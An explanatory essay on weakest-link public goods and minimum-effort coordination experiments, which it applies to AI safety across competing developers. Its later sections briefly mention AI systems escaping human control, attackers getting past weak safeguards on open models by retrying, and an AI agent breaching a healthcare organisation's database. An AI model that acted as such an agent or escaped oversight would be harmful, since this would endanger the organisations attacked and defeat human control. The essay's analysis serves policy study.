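# The weakest-link coordination game and AI safety as a weakest-link public good

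## What is a weakest-link public good, and what is the minimum-effort game?

A weakest-link public good is one that everyone in a group shares, at a level set by the smallest individual contribution. The usual example is a low-lying island ringed by dikes. Each landowner builds the stretch along their own shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. The UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer described such goods in 1983. Game theorists study the same structure as the minimum-effort game, in which each player receives a reward set by the lowest effort in the group, minus an amount that rises with their own effort. Economists have applied the idea to teamwork and computer security. Writers on AI policy have since applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI models, claiming that AI is only as safe as the least careful of these companies.

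### Three composition rules

A public good benefits everyone, nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and one person's use does not reduce it. Examples range from street lighting to a stable climate. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to free ride, which means leaving the cost to others. When free riding is common, the group gets less of the good than its members would willingly have paid for together, which is called underprovision.

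How bad underprovision gets depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that they simply add up. Hirshleifer set that case beside two others, and Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, credit him with the term "social composition function" for the rule that turns individual contributions into the shared amount. "Composition rule" is a plainer name for the same thing. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people, and X is the amount that all of them receive, the three rules are:

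- Summation rule: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link rule: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot rule: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions follow the summation rule, because every country's cuts count towards one total. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, an invented island whose citizens each decide privately how strong a dike to build on their own land. His example of the best-shot rule was a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community, which any one member's effort might secure. Asteroid defence, the example in Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), fits the best-shot rule well because one successful interception protects everybody.

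The same good can fall under any of the three rules, depending on how it is produced. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a besieged city, whose safety may depend on the total work that the builders put into one wall, on the height of that wall at its lowest point, or on the height of the highest of several walls. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a note correcting one diagram in the original article, gives a formula that also covers cases in between. The amount of the good is a weighted sum of the contributions, with weights assigned by rank from the smallest contribution to the largest. Weights of 1 throughout give the summation rule, and a weight of 1 on the smallest contribution with 0 on all the others gives the weakest-link rule. Weights that shrink gradually, such as 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, describe a good for which the smallest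 contribution matters most but the larger ones still help.

Even Anarchia may not be a pure weakest-link case. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an islander could build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland boundary. On a square island with two owners, each owner's coast is two sides long, and adding one more side's length of dike along the boundary keeps that owner safe whatever the neighbour does. This is wasteful, since the two would need five sides of dike between them when four would protect the whole island. But it breaks the weakest-link rule, which holds only where nobody can protect themselves separately. The harm may also fall unevenly. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post, describes landowners along a stream who must each clear debris from their own stretch. A blockage floods only the landowners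 upstream of it.

### Why free riding is weaker under the weakest-link rule

Hirshleifer's main claim was that the weakest-link rule considerably reduces underprovision and the best-shot rule worsens it. Suppose ten islanders each value one more unit of protection at $3, and one unit of building costs $5. Under the summation rule, that unit of protection is worth $30 to the island, but nobody builds it because the builder would pay $5 for a personal benefit of $3. Under the weakest-link rule, one more unit of protection takes ten units of building, one on each stretch. That costs $50 for a benefit of $30, so the island is right to do without it. If each islander instead values the unit at $6, it is worth $60 to the island and still costs $50, and any islander who expects the other nine to build will pay $5 to get $6 of protection. Each islander's interest then matches the island's, and nobody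 can free-ride, because an islander who skimps loses protection along with everyone else.

Varian proves a general version of this for people with identical costs and benefits. Under the summation rule, the efficient total grows with the size of the group but the total people choose to provide stays the same, so the shortfall widens. Self-interested people can sustain the efficient level under the weakest-link rule, however large the group.

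The best-shot rule is worse than summation because small contributions no longer add up. Three people willing to put in $2 each can together pay for a $5 unit of a summation good, but under the best-shot rule two of the three payments buy nothing, so everyone does best to wait for somebody else. This half of the claim is less robust. In Varian's model, where cost is proportional to effort, one person provides everything under the summation rule too, so the two rules give the same result. A best-shot good may also be easy to supply when one member of the group is rich and has a lot to lose, which is how Econ Focus explains why wealthy countries lead in tracking asteroids.

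Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why people have historically been unusually unselfish in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, the weakest-link rule comes close to applying, and anyone who abandons their post also endangers themselves. Behaviour that looks like sacrifice is then at least partly self-interest. The explanation is most convincing when nobody else can cover each person's position. It is weaker for a line of two hundred people passing sandbags, where one absentee probably changes very little.

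When people differ in their benefits or costs, the good can be underprovided again. Suppose nine of the ten islanders value the extra unit at $6 and the tenth values it at only $4. The island would gain $58 for $50, but the tenth islander will not pay $5 for a benefit worth $4, and the other nine have no reason to build higher than the tenth does. Nobody is free riding, since the tenth islander goes without the protection too. In Varian's analysis, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. If members' costs vary randomly, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort, so weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow.

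### The minimum-effort game

Suppose that everyone is alike, so that this difficulty disappears. A problem remains, and it shows most clearly in the version of the game that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put to their experimental subjects. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others choose, and then receives

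payoff = a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort) + c

with a greater than b. In the main version a was $0.20, b was $0.10, and c, a constant that kept payoffs from going negative, was $0.60. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the resulting payoffs in dollars. The empty cells are impossible, because the lowest effort in the group cannot be higher than one's own.

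| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 6 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

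If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10, the lowest payoff in the table.

Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose everyone chooses 4 and earns $1.00. A player who moves up to 5 pays another $0.10 without raising the lowest effort, so they earn $0.90. A player who moves down to 3 saves $0.10 but loses $0.20 because the lowest effort falls to 3, so they also earn $0.90. The same calculation applies at every level, though only one of the two moves is possible at each end of the scale. A player who knew the others' choices would therefore do best to match the lowest of them. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) writes this best reply as the minimum of everyone else's investments.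 The game has seven such equilibria, and all players rank them in the same order, with 7 at the top.

That agreement separates the game from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The difference is easy to see with two players and two choices. The weakest-link payoffs below come from a textbook example that Brooks reproduces, in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. The summation payoffs are invented for comparison. Contributing still costs 1, but each contribution gives each player 0.75.

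| Own choice | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: contribute | 1 | −1 |
| Weakest-link: do not | 0 | 0 |
| Summation: contribute | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Summation: do not | 0.75 | 0 |

With the summation payoffs, holding back is better in both columns, though both players would prefer 0.5 each to nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even a player certain that the other will contribute would hold back. With the weakest-link payoffs, a player with that certainty does better by contributing. Crawford finds no ordinary incentive problem in the minimum-effort game because the best outcome for the group is an equilibrium and is also best for each member.

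### The risk in choosing a high effort

The players know the rules and the payoffs exactly but don't know what the others will choose, a condition that game theorists call strategic uncertainty. One more unit of effort always costs b, but it returns a only if every other player's effort is at least as high. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, write the expected gain, with the payoffs above, as −0.1 + 0.2 × M, where M is the probability that all the others reach the higher level. The extra unit is worth its cost only if M is greater than b/a, which is 1/2. The threshold is also 1/2 for a player choosing between 1 and 7 when the others will either all choose 7 or include someone who chooses 1, because choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 in the first case and loses $0.60 in the second.

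Even odds are harder to reach than they sound because they apply to all the other players at once. If each of the others in a group of n players independently reaches the higher level with probability p, then M = pⁿ⁻¹, and the condition becomes pⁿ⁻¹ > 1/2.

| Group size | How likely each other player must be to match | Chance that all match if each is 90% likely to | Expected gain from one more unit at 90% |
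|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | +$0.080 |
| 4 | 79% | 73% | +$0.046 |
| 16 | 95.5% | 21% | −$0.059 |

So a player who thinks each of the others is 90% likely to match should raise their effort in a group of four but not in a group of sixteen. Even if the benefit were ten times the cost, so that b/a fell to 1/10, each of the fifteen others would still have to be about 86% likely to match for raising effort to be worthwhile. The risk disappears only when effort is free. The list of equilibria is the same for every positive b below a and for every group size, so it is a poor guide to how risky high effort is.

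The calculation assumes that people choose independently. If the others will all do the same thing, perhaps because they have read the same instructions or share the same habits, then relying on fifteen people is no harder than relying on one, and 50% confidence is enough in a group of any size. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) draws the same distinction for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where adding players raises strategic uncertainty only for someone who believes that the others choose independently. Real groups presumably fall somewhere between fully independent and identical choices.

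Hirshleifer expected the players to settle on the best equilibrium. One of his arguments, as Varian reports it, imagines that they move in turn. The first player knows that the next will see the choice and match it, up to the level the next player wants, so the first has no reason to start low, and only the best equilibrium remains. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for his predictions in experiments where the players moved in turn. But moving in turn removes much of the uncertainty that makes high effort risky. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt his expectation. Cornes and Hartley studied composition rules under which low contributions count for more than high ones but don't alone determine the outcome, and showed that each such rule in the family they examined has a single equilibrium.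 As the rule approaches the pure minimum, that equilibrium approaches one of the many that the weakest-link rule allows, typically not the best one.

When everyone chooses at once, no player can match an earlier choice. Even if the best equilibrium is the obvious one to aim for, Crawford observes that a player must also believe it is obvious enough for all the others to trust that everyone sees it. Two people can plausibly believe that of each other, but when van Huyck and colleagues had groups of 14 to 16 students play the game, effort fell quickly towards 1.

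## What happens when people play the game, and what raises their effort?

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, reports that 31% of the students in these large groups chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. The rest chose levels in between. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and it was the most common choice in every group.

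The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University. They could not communicate, they stayed in the same group from round to round, and after each round they learned only the group's lowest effort. A typical two-hour session could pay from about $6 to $35, so they had some reason to care. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a few sessions in which everyone saw all the choices, but judging by Crawford's 1991 account, this probably made little difference.

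Several of the groups then played on with different payoffs. When effort became free, 84% of the students chose 7 immediately, and 96% chose it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students understood the game well enough, since they chose high effort as soon as it carried no risk. But their recent success in nearly all choosing 7 did not keep effort high once the cost was back.

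Some of the same people later played in pairs, with the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds, despite having just been through two collapses. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. In their first round, 37% of the re-matched players chose 7, only slightly more than the 31% in the large groups, so group size seems to have mattered mostly through what happened after the first round.

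Harrison and Hirshleifer's more encouraging results, published a year earlier, also came from pairs. When the players submitted sealed bids at the same time instead of moving in turn, they made only "some partial progress" towards the efficient level. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both indicate that two people can often reach high effort, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's results give no reason to expect the same of fifteen people choosing at the same time.

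### Why large groups slide

Crawford explains the difference with a simplified game with two effort levels. High effort yields 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always yields 1. Suppose first that a large population plays this game in random pairs. High effort then has a higher average payoff as long as fewer than half the population choose low effort, so a few low choices do little harm.

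When the whole population plays as one group, high effort is still an equilibrium, but one person switching to low effort by mistake is enough to end it. That switch cuts the payoff from high effort from 2 to 0, so low effort becomes the better choice for everybody else. One person can't reverse the change, because someone who switches to high effort when all the others are low gets 0 instead of 1 and does better by switching back.

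In the experiment, it didn't take a mistake to bring the group's minimum down, because some people chose low numbers from the start. If each of fifteen other players has a 2% chance of choosing 1, at least one will do so about a quarter of the time, and a choice of 2 or 3 does nearly as much damage.

Crawford's 1997 paper turns this into a model of learning. Each player starts with a private guess, then moves some of the way towards the latest announced minimum, with some random variation. This variation makes the group's effort drift downwards, because an unusually low choice lowers the minimum but an unusually high one doesn't raise it. The drift stops once players can predict one another and the variation dies away. The model also fits a related game in which payoffs depend on the group's median effort. One unusually low choice hardly changes the median, and groups of nine settled at their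 first median.

A different explanation comes from Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. It uses a potential function, which is a single formula for the whole group with a special property: when any one player changes their effort, the formula's value changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. For the minimum-effort game it is

V = a × (lowest effort) − b × (sum of everyone's efforts)

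with a and b as in the payoff formula. Players who adjust their effort to earn more are therefore also pushing V upwards, whether they know it or not. If all n players choose the same effort e, the formula becomes

V = (a − nb) × e

When nb is greater than a, V is highest at the lowest effort. With the original payoffs of a = $0.20 and b = $0.10, this happens in any group larger than two. V is zero at every effort level for a pair, −0.10e for a group of three and −1.30e for a group of fifteen.

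This condition is much harder to meet than efficiency. High effort is worth its cost to the group whenever a exceeds b, but it maximises the potential function only when a exceeds nb, so that one member's benefit covers the whole group's spending. For fifteen people with a benefit of $0.20 a unit, effort would have to cost less than about 1.3 cents a unit.

Although every common effort level is an equilibrium, people's imprecision again helps explain why a group should end up where V is highest. Goeree and Holt suppose that players move towards higher payoffs but make random errors along the way. In earlier work with Simon Anderson, they showed that this process leads to choices that balance a high V against random scatter, with more scatter when the errors are larger.

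In an experiment at the University of Virginia, students played the game in sessions of ten, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. Each student chose an effort from 110 to 170 and earned the lower of the pair's two efforts in cents, minus the cost of their own effort. Each unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent in three sessions and three quarters of a cent in three others. Choices began near the middle of the range in all six sessions, but over the last three rounds they averaged 159 in the low-cost sessions and 126 in the high-cost ones. Two more sessions used groups of three, with effort costing a tenth of a cent per unit in one and half a cent in the other.

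The middle column below puts the results of both experiments on one scale, n × b/a, which is the number of players multiplied by the ratio of cost to benefit. The potential function favours high effort when this value is below 1 and low effort when it is above 1.

| Group | n × b/a | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 players, free effort (van Huyck and colleagues) | 0 | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
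| Re-matched threes, cheap effort (Goeree and Holt) | 0.3 | Rose to the top of the range |
| Re-matched pairs, cheap effort (Goeree and Holt) | 0.5 | Average of 159 out of 170 |
| Re-matched pairs (van Huyck and colleagues) | 1 | No clear trend |
| Re-matched pairs, expensive effort (Goeree and Holt) | 1.5 | Average of 126, where the minimum was 110 |
| Re-matched threes, expensive effort (Goeree and Holt) | 1.5 | Fell to roughly 129 |
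| 14–16 players, original payoffs (van Huyck and colleagues) | 7–8 | 72% at the lowest effort by round 10 |

That is a good fit for such a simple formula, though each result for groups of three comes from a single session. The formula also fits an experiment by Knez and Camerer, which Goeree and Holt cite. Effort cost half its benefit in that experiment, and efficiency fell most sharply between groups of two and groups of three, where the formula changes sign.

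The formula favors neither high nor low effort for fixed pairs, yet nearly all of them climbed to 7. Presumably a player who keeps the same partner can accept a loss for a round or two by choosing 7, hoping the partner will follow.

In the long run, Crawford expects the scatter to disappear and the group to settle on one equilibrium, while Goeree and Holt expect some scatter to remain. Goeree and Holt's data give some support to each view. In two sessions that ran for twenty rounds, average effort levelled off after the sixth or seventh round, between the two ends of the range. But the groups of three for whom effort cost little settled at the highest effort, with no scatter left.

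Myung and Romero (2013) found that raising the cost of effort lowers effort, as expected, but also makes groups settle faster. Average earnings mostly fall as the cost increases, then rise again when it is very high, because groups waste fewer rounds on mismatched efforts before giving up.

### Changing the rewards

Raising the benefit works much like lowering the cost. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of the experiments, describe a game with five effort levels in which Brandts and Cooper held the payoff at the lowest level constant and raised the payoff at the best equilibrium, in effect a bonus for succeeding together. Groups coordinated successfully more often as the bonus became significantly larger.

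Competition between groups also raises effort. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel set groups of seven against each other. The group with the lower minimum earned nothing, and the other earned according to its own minimum. Effort was much higher than without a rival, and still significantly higher when the losing group earned less instead of nothing. The lowest effort is attractive mainly because it guarantees a payoff whatever anyone else does. This kind of competition removes that guarantee, because a group with a minimum of 1 can lose to a group with a minimum of 2.

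Effort also rises when players can try raising it in smaller steps or at lower cost. Berninghaus and Ehrhart gave groups more rounds, each worth proportionately less, so that a failed attempt to lead the group upwards cost little. Effort rose, though not all the way to the best equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin offered 101 effort levels instead of seven, in games where the deciding effort was the second or fourth lowest in the group, and effort gradually rose. Their experiment also doubled the number of rounds, so Devetag and Ortmann cannot say which change was responsible.

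### Messages, monitoring and commitment

Other remedies leave the payoffs unchanged and try to change what players believe about one another. Blume and Ortmann used the original payoff table but let each player first send a costless message of the form "I intend to play action …". The messages were not binding, but more players started at the best equilibrium and groups converged on it quickly.

Non-binding messages can work in this game because the payoffs give players little reason to lie. Someone who plans to choose 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by persuading the others to choose 7. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out that this is not true of every coordination game. In some, a player who plans to play safe still earns more if the other player takes the risk, so a promise to cooperate is weaker evidence of what that player will do. Experiments by Clark,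 Kay and Sefton comparing two-player games of both types support this conjecture.

Messages may matter even more when people do not know how much effort is needed. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports a laboratory study of public goods that appear only when provision reaches a threshold, and subjects were not told the exact threshold. This uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for another person's low contribution, but it did not affect contributions under the summation rule. Non-binding pledges made success more likely under both rules and helped most under the weakest-link rule.

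Players can also show their expectations by paying to take part. In an auction experiment that Crawford describes, eighteen people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. Without the auction, all six groups settled on inefficient equilibria. With it, all eight groups bid the price up to a level that only the best equilibrium's payoff could cover, then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. Anyone who pays that much presumably expects high effort and intends to supply it. Cachon and Camerer charged a fixed fee instead and found the same kind of improvement in both the median and the minimum game. They attributed this to people avoiding choices that guarantee a loss and expecting others to do the same.

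Players can coordinate on high effort without communicating if they see enough of one another's choices. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, let players watch one another's choices in real time, and almost all groups reached the best equilibrium. But when players were arranged in a notional circle and saw only their immediate neighbours' choices, they did no better than groups with no monitoring. This makes sense under the weakest-link rule, because a player whose two neighbours choose high effort can still lose out if someone else in the circle chooses low effort.

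In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) had players communicate before the game while gradually binding themselves to what they had said. In theory, this leaves the best outcome as the only one that players should reach, whereas ordinary talk leaves all the equilibria in place. In the laboratory, the procedure raised payoffs significantly and produced more efficient results than several kinds of non-binding communication. Committing step by step reduces the risk that discourages high effort, because no one has to take all of it before the others have moved.

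Weber tried to carry the success of small groups over to larger ones. He let a small group establish high effort, then added members slowly and made sure each newcomer knew the group's history. High effort could survive the growth under these conditions. The newcomers knew that people had kept their effort up even when it cost them money. The Texas students, by contrast, had built their record of high effort in rounds where effort was free, so they couldn't tell from it how the group would behave when effort was risky. They abandoned 7 as soon as effort cost money again.

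### Is coordination failure the rule or the exception?

In his 2003 book *Behavioral Game Theory*, Colin Camerer listed "coordination failure is common" as one of the basic conclusions of this research. Devetag and Ortmann reply that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it.

Critics accept the original result, and several teams that used the same payoff table with groups of 6 to 14 found the same decline in effort. But the critics argue that the conditions were unusually hard. Outside the laboratory, people talk, watch each other and deal with the same partners repeatedly, and experiments suggest that each of these tends to raise effort. The critics therefore argue that failure becomes rarer as experiments become more like ordinary life.

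This is persuasive evidence that groups can avoid failure, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. Economists ran many of these experiments to find remedies, so the share of treatments that succeeded is not a reliable estimate of the share of real groups that succeed. Devetag and Ortmann concede that a summary of the literature can hardly settle the question, because researchers have not matched the costs, benefits and group sizes in the laboratory to real cases. The remedies can also be fragile, as in the experiment where players saw only their neighbours. Seventeen years after the survey appeared as a working paper, Avoyan and Ramos still described failures in this game as "robust and persistent".

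Camerer and his critics can both be right about the experiments. A large group with costly effort will very probably end up near the lowest effort level if its members cannot talk, observe one another or commit. How common failure is in practice depends on how many real groups are in that position, which these experiments did not measure.

### When language models play

Language models' effort does not seem to fall the way students' does. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on six economic games. In the standard version of the weakest-link game, ten players, split into two groups of five, each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the lowest effort of all ten, minus their own effort. The researchers ran 50 five-round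 simulations for each model.

Effort costs half its benefit here, as it did in Texas, and n × b/a is 5, so the potential function strongly favours zero effort. Yet 64% of the results were close to the best outcome, making this by far the easiest of the six games for the models. In a game where each player does better by taking from a common pool, regardless of what the others do, only 0.5% of results came that close.

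The comparison calls for caution because the instructions may have encouraged the models to choose high effort. The standard wording told them that everyone would do best if all chose 10, then warned that this required trust. An alternative wording left that sentence out and made no difference to the results across the six games, but it still described the task as coordinating on high effort.

The other reason is that each simulation used ten copies of one model. Copies are likely to make similar choices, which makes high effort much less risky. This may also be why Kumar and colleagues found no credible effect of group size across their games, although they tested only a narrow range of sizes. Ten different models might do considerably worse. The experiment also left out the strongest available models, since none of those it used had more than 70 billion parameters.

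However, copies of the same model do not always do well together. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model on a range of one-shot games without communication, telling each copy that its counterpart was identical. In most types of two-player game, they scored above a benchmark based on Nash equilibrium. In teams they were far less reliable, and most models scored below the benchmark when there were three possible actions instead of two.

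## Is AI safety only as strong as the least careful developer?

These experiments are relevant to AI developers only if AI safety really follows the weakest-link rule. The argument that it does has three premises:

- An unsafe AI system could harm everyone, not just its developer and its users.
- One such system is enough.
- Other developers' care does not offset the harm.

If all three are true, a careful developer's extra precautions protect nobody while a careless one is at work. The argument concerns large dangers, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps somebody make a biological weapon. Many ordinary harms do not spread as far. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice endangers the people who consult it, but not those who use a better chatbot.

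### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for an extreme version of the weakest-link view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, built with anything like today's methods. They think no developer is careful enough to build it safely, so each developer contributes to safety by not building it, and that restraint achieves nothing if even one developer goes ahead.

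The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, makes a milder version of this claim. Earlier editions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current edition separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry because, Anthropic argues, the overall risk depends on many developers. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

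That last worry assumes that good research at one company can help everyone. This is closer to the best-shot rule than to the strict weakest-link rule, under which a careful developer's work would make no difference. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that it should not hold back alone.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still release dangerous ones. The paper gives this as a reason not to rely on self-regulation. Anthropic also wants third parties to oversee all frontier developers, but it further concludes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard by itself.

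AI governance researchers tend to apply the weakest-link rule to only part of the problem. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a paper written with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) noted that some collective problems in AI depend mainly on one actor's effort, while others need contributions from many. This distinction is coarser than Hirshleifer's because it doesn't separate the summation and weakest-link rules, which both involve many contributors.

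*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (March 2025), applies all three rules. It places shared standards for assessing safety under "aggregate efforts", which corresponds to summation. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring come under the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development in one country could endanger every other, much as a disease can cross borders. Technical breakthroughs, such as better ways of proving that software behaves as intended, come under the best-shot rule.

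These categories overlap. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. If many did, the country with the laxest rules could undo much of other countries' work, so safety standards would partly follow the weakest-link rule too.

Their weak links are countries. Varian's analysis of computer systems suggests that, among developers, the one with the least to gain from safety relative to its cost would set the overall level of safety. It could be a company that has fallen behind, for which every month of testing is expensive, or one so close to bankruptcy that it has little left to lose from an accident, even if its managers are not unusually reckless.

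If each extra unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk, then in Varian's model a developer acting alone accepts a risk proportional to its cost of effort divided by its benefit from safety. A developer with the same costs as its rivals but a twentieth of the benefit will accept twenty times their risk, for example 20% where they accept 1%.

### Accidents

Suppose that three developers run risks of 1%, 1% and 20% of accidentally causing a global catastrophe. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

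total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three developers' risks. The table compares this total with the strict weakest-link rule, under which the total is simply the largest individual risk.

| Developers' risks | Total if independent | Total under the strict weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 20% | 21.6% | 20% |
| 1%, 1%, 10% | 11.8% | 10% |
| 0.5%, 0.5%, 20% | 20.8% | 20% |
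| 5%, 5%, 5% | 14.3% | 5% |
| 5%, 5%, 2.5% | 12.0% | 5% |
| Six developers at 5% each | 26.5% | 5% |

When one developer is much more dangerous than the others, the weakest-link rule is a good approximation. Halving the largest risk cuts the total risk from 21.6% to 11.8%, while halving both small ones cuts it only to 20.8%. When all three developers run a risk of 5%, the rule is badly wrong. Any one of them can cut the total from 14.3% to 12.0% by halving its own risk, although under the strict rule this would have no effect. Going from three such developers to six nearly doubles the total, even though the lowest standard stays the same.

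Small independent risks combine almost by addition, so this is the summation rule applied to risks. In the example with one careless developer, cutting that developer's risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, lowers the total by 0.98 points. Cutting a careful developer's risk by one point, from 1% to zero, lowers it by 0.79 points, which is not much less. Care by the others therefore still helps, but the careless developer deserves the most attention because it has far more risk to remove, probably at a lower cost per point.

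Independence is a strong assumption, however, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar training methods. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control a very capable system, determines how much care is enough. Then whenever one developer's methods fail, those of every less careful developer fail too, and the total risk equals the largest individual risk, as under the weakest-link rule. At the opposite extreme, if no two developers' failures ever coincide, the total risk is the sum of the individual risks.

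If three developers have accident risks of 1%, 1% and 20%, the chance of at least one accident is between 20% and 22%, however the accidents are related. If each has a 5% risk, the chance is between 5% and 15%. Whether the weakest-link rule describes similar developers depends on how much their failures share causes, and nobody has good data on that for catastrophic accidents.

The calculation also takes for granted that every developer can build something dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that the careless developer would lose control of such a system 20% of the time but has only a 1 in 40 chance of building one. Its contribution falls to 0.5% and the total to about 2.5%, most of which now comes from the two careful leaders. (Some models of AI races go further and count only the leader's or the winner's caution.)

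A developer may be behind only for a while. If it later reaches the same capability with the same practices, its 20% risk returns, unless others have used the time to build defences or improve its methods.

### Misuse

Deliberate misuse fits the weakest-link rule better than accidents do, because people who want to misuse AI can choose the least protected model capable of the task. If two capable models refuse 99% of dangerous requests and a third refuses 20%, an attacker who knows this will use the third. Raising the first two models' refusal rate to 99.9% makes no difference to that attacker.

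Which models matter depends on the task. Anthropic's framework distinguishes models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon from models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new one. A badly protected model with only the first ability is a weak link for known weapons but not for new ones. A well-protected model can also become a weak link if someone steals its weights, which is why Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover theft as well as misuse by customers.

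Recent cyberattacks show attackers choosing in roughly this way. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers combined software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that skilled attackers could turn easily available open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, into powerful hacking tools. Older open models have safeguards that are easy to overcome, and an attacker who is refused can start a new session and try again.

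Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target to an AI agent and asked for a way in, without specifying which services to examine or how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

The illegal resellers give attackers access to models that companies run on their own servers, so better safeguards on open models might send some attackers to resold access instead of stopping them. That fits the weakest-link rule, since closing one route does little while another stays open, but it means that the weak link is not always an open-weight model.

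However, the risk depends only partly on what attackers can obtain. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the incidents. The agency also said that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they would otherwise lack, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An organisation can therefore largely protect itself by keeping its systems up to date, whatever model an attacker uses. Brooks objects to Anarchia on similar grounds, since an islander could build a dike around their own land and stop depending on the neighbours.

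Decisions by open-weight developers are also unusually important because a developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw it. Even if the open-weight developer's next model is safer, the previous one remains just as available.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to reduce the danger before release by removing hacking material from the model's training data. This makes more sense for an open-weight model than relying on refusals, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. They could also retrain it to hack, but that should take more work.

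On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering and 33% for its predecessor. The filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Test scores do not translate directly into harm, but on this measure the company still gave the public a much stronger hacking tool than its last one.

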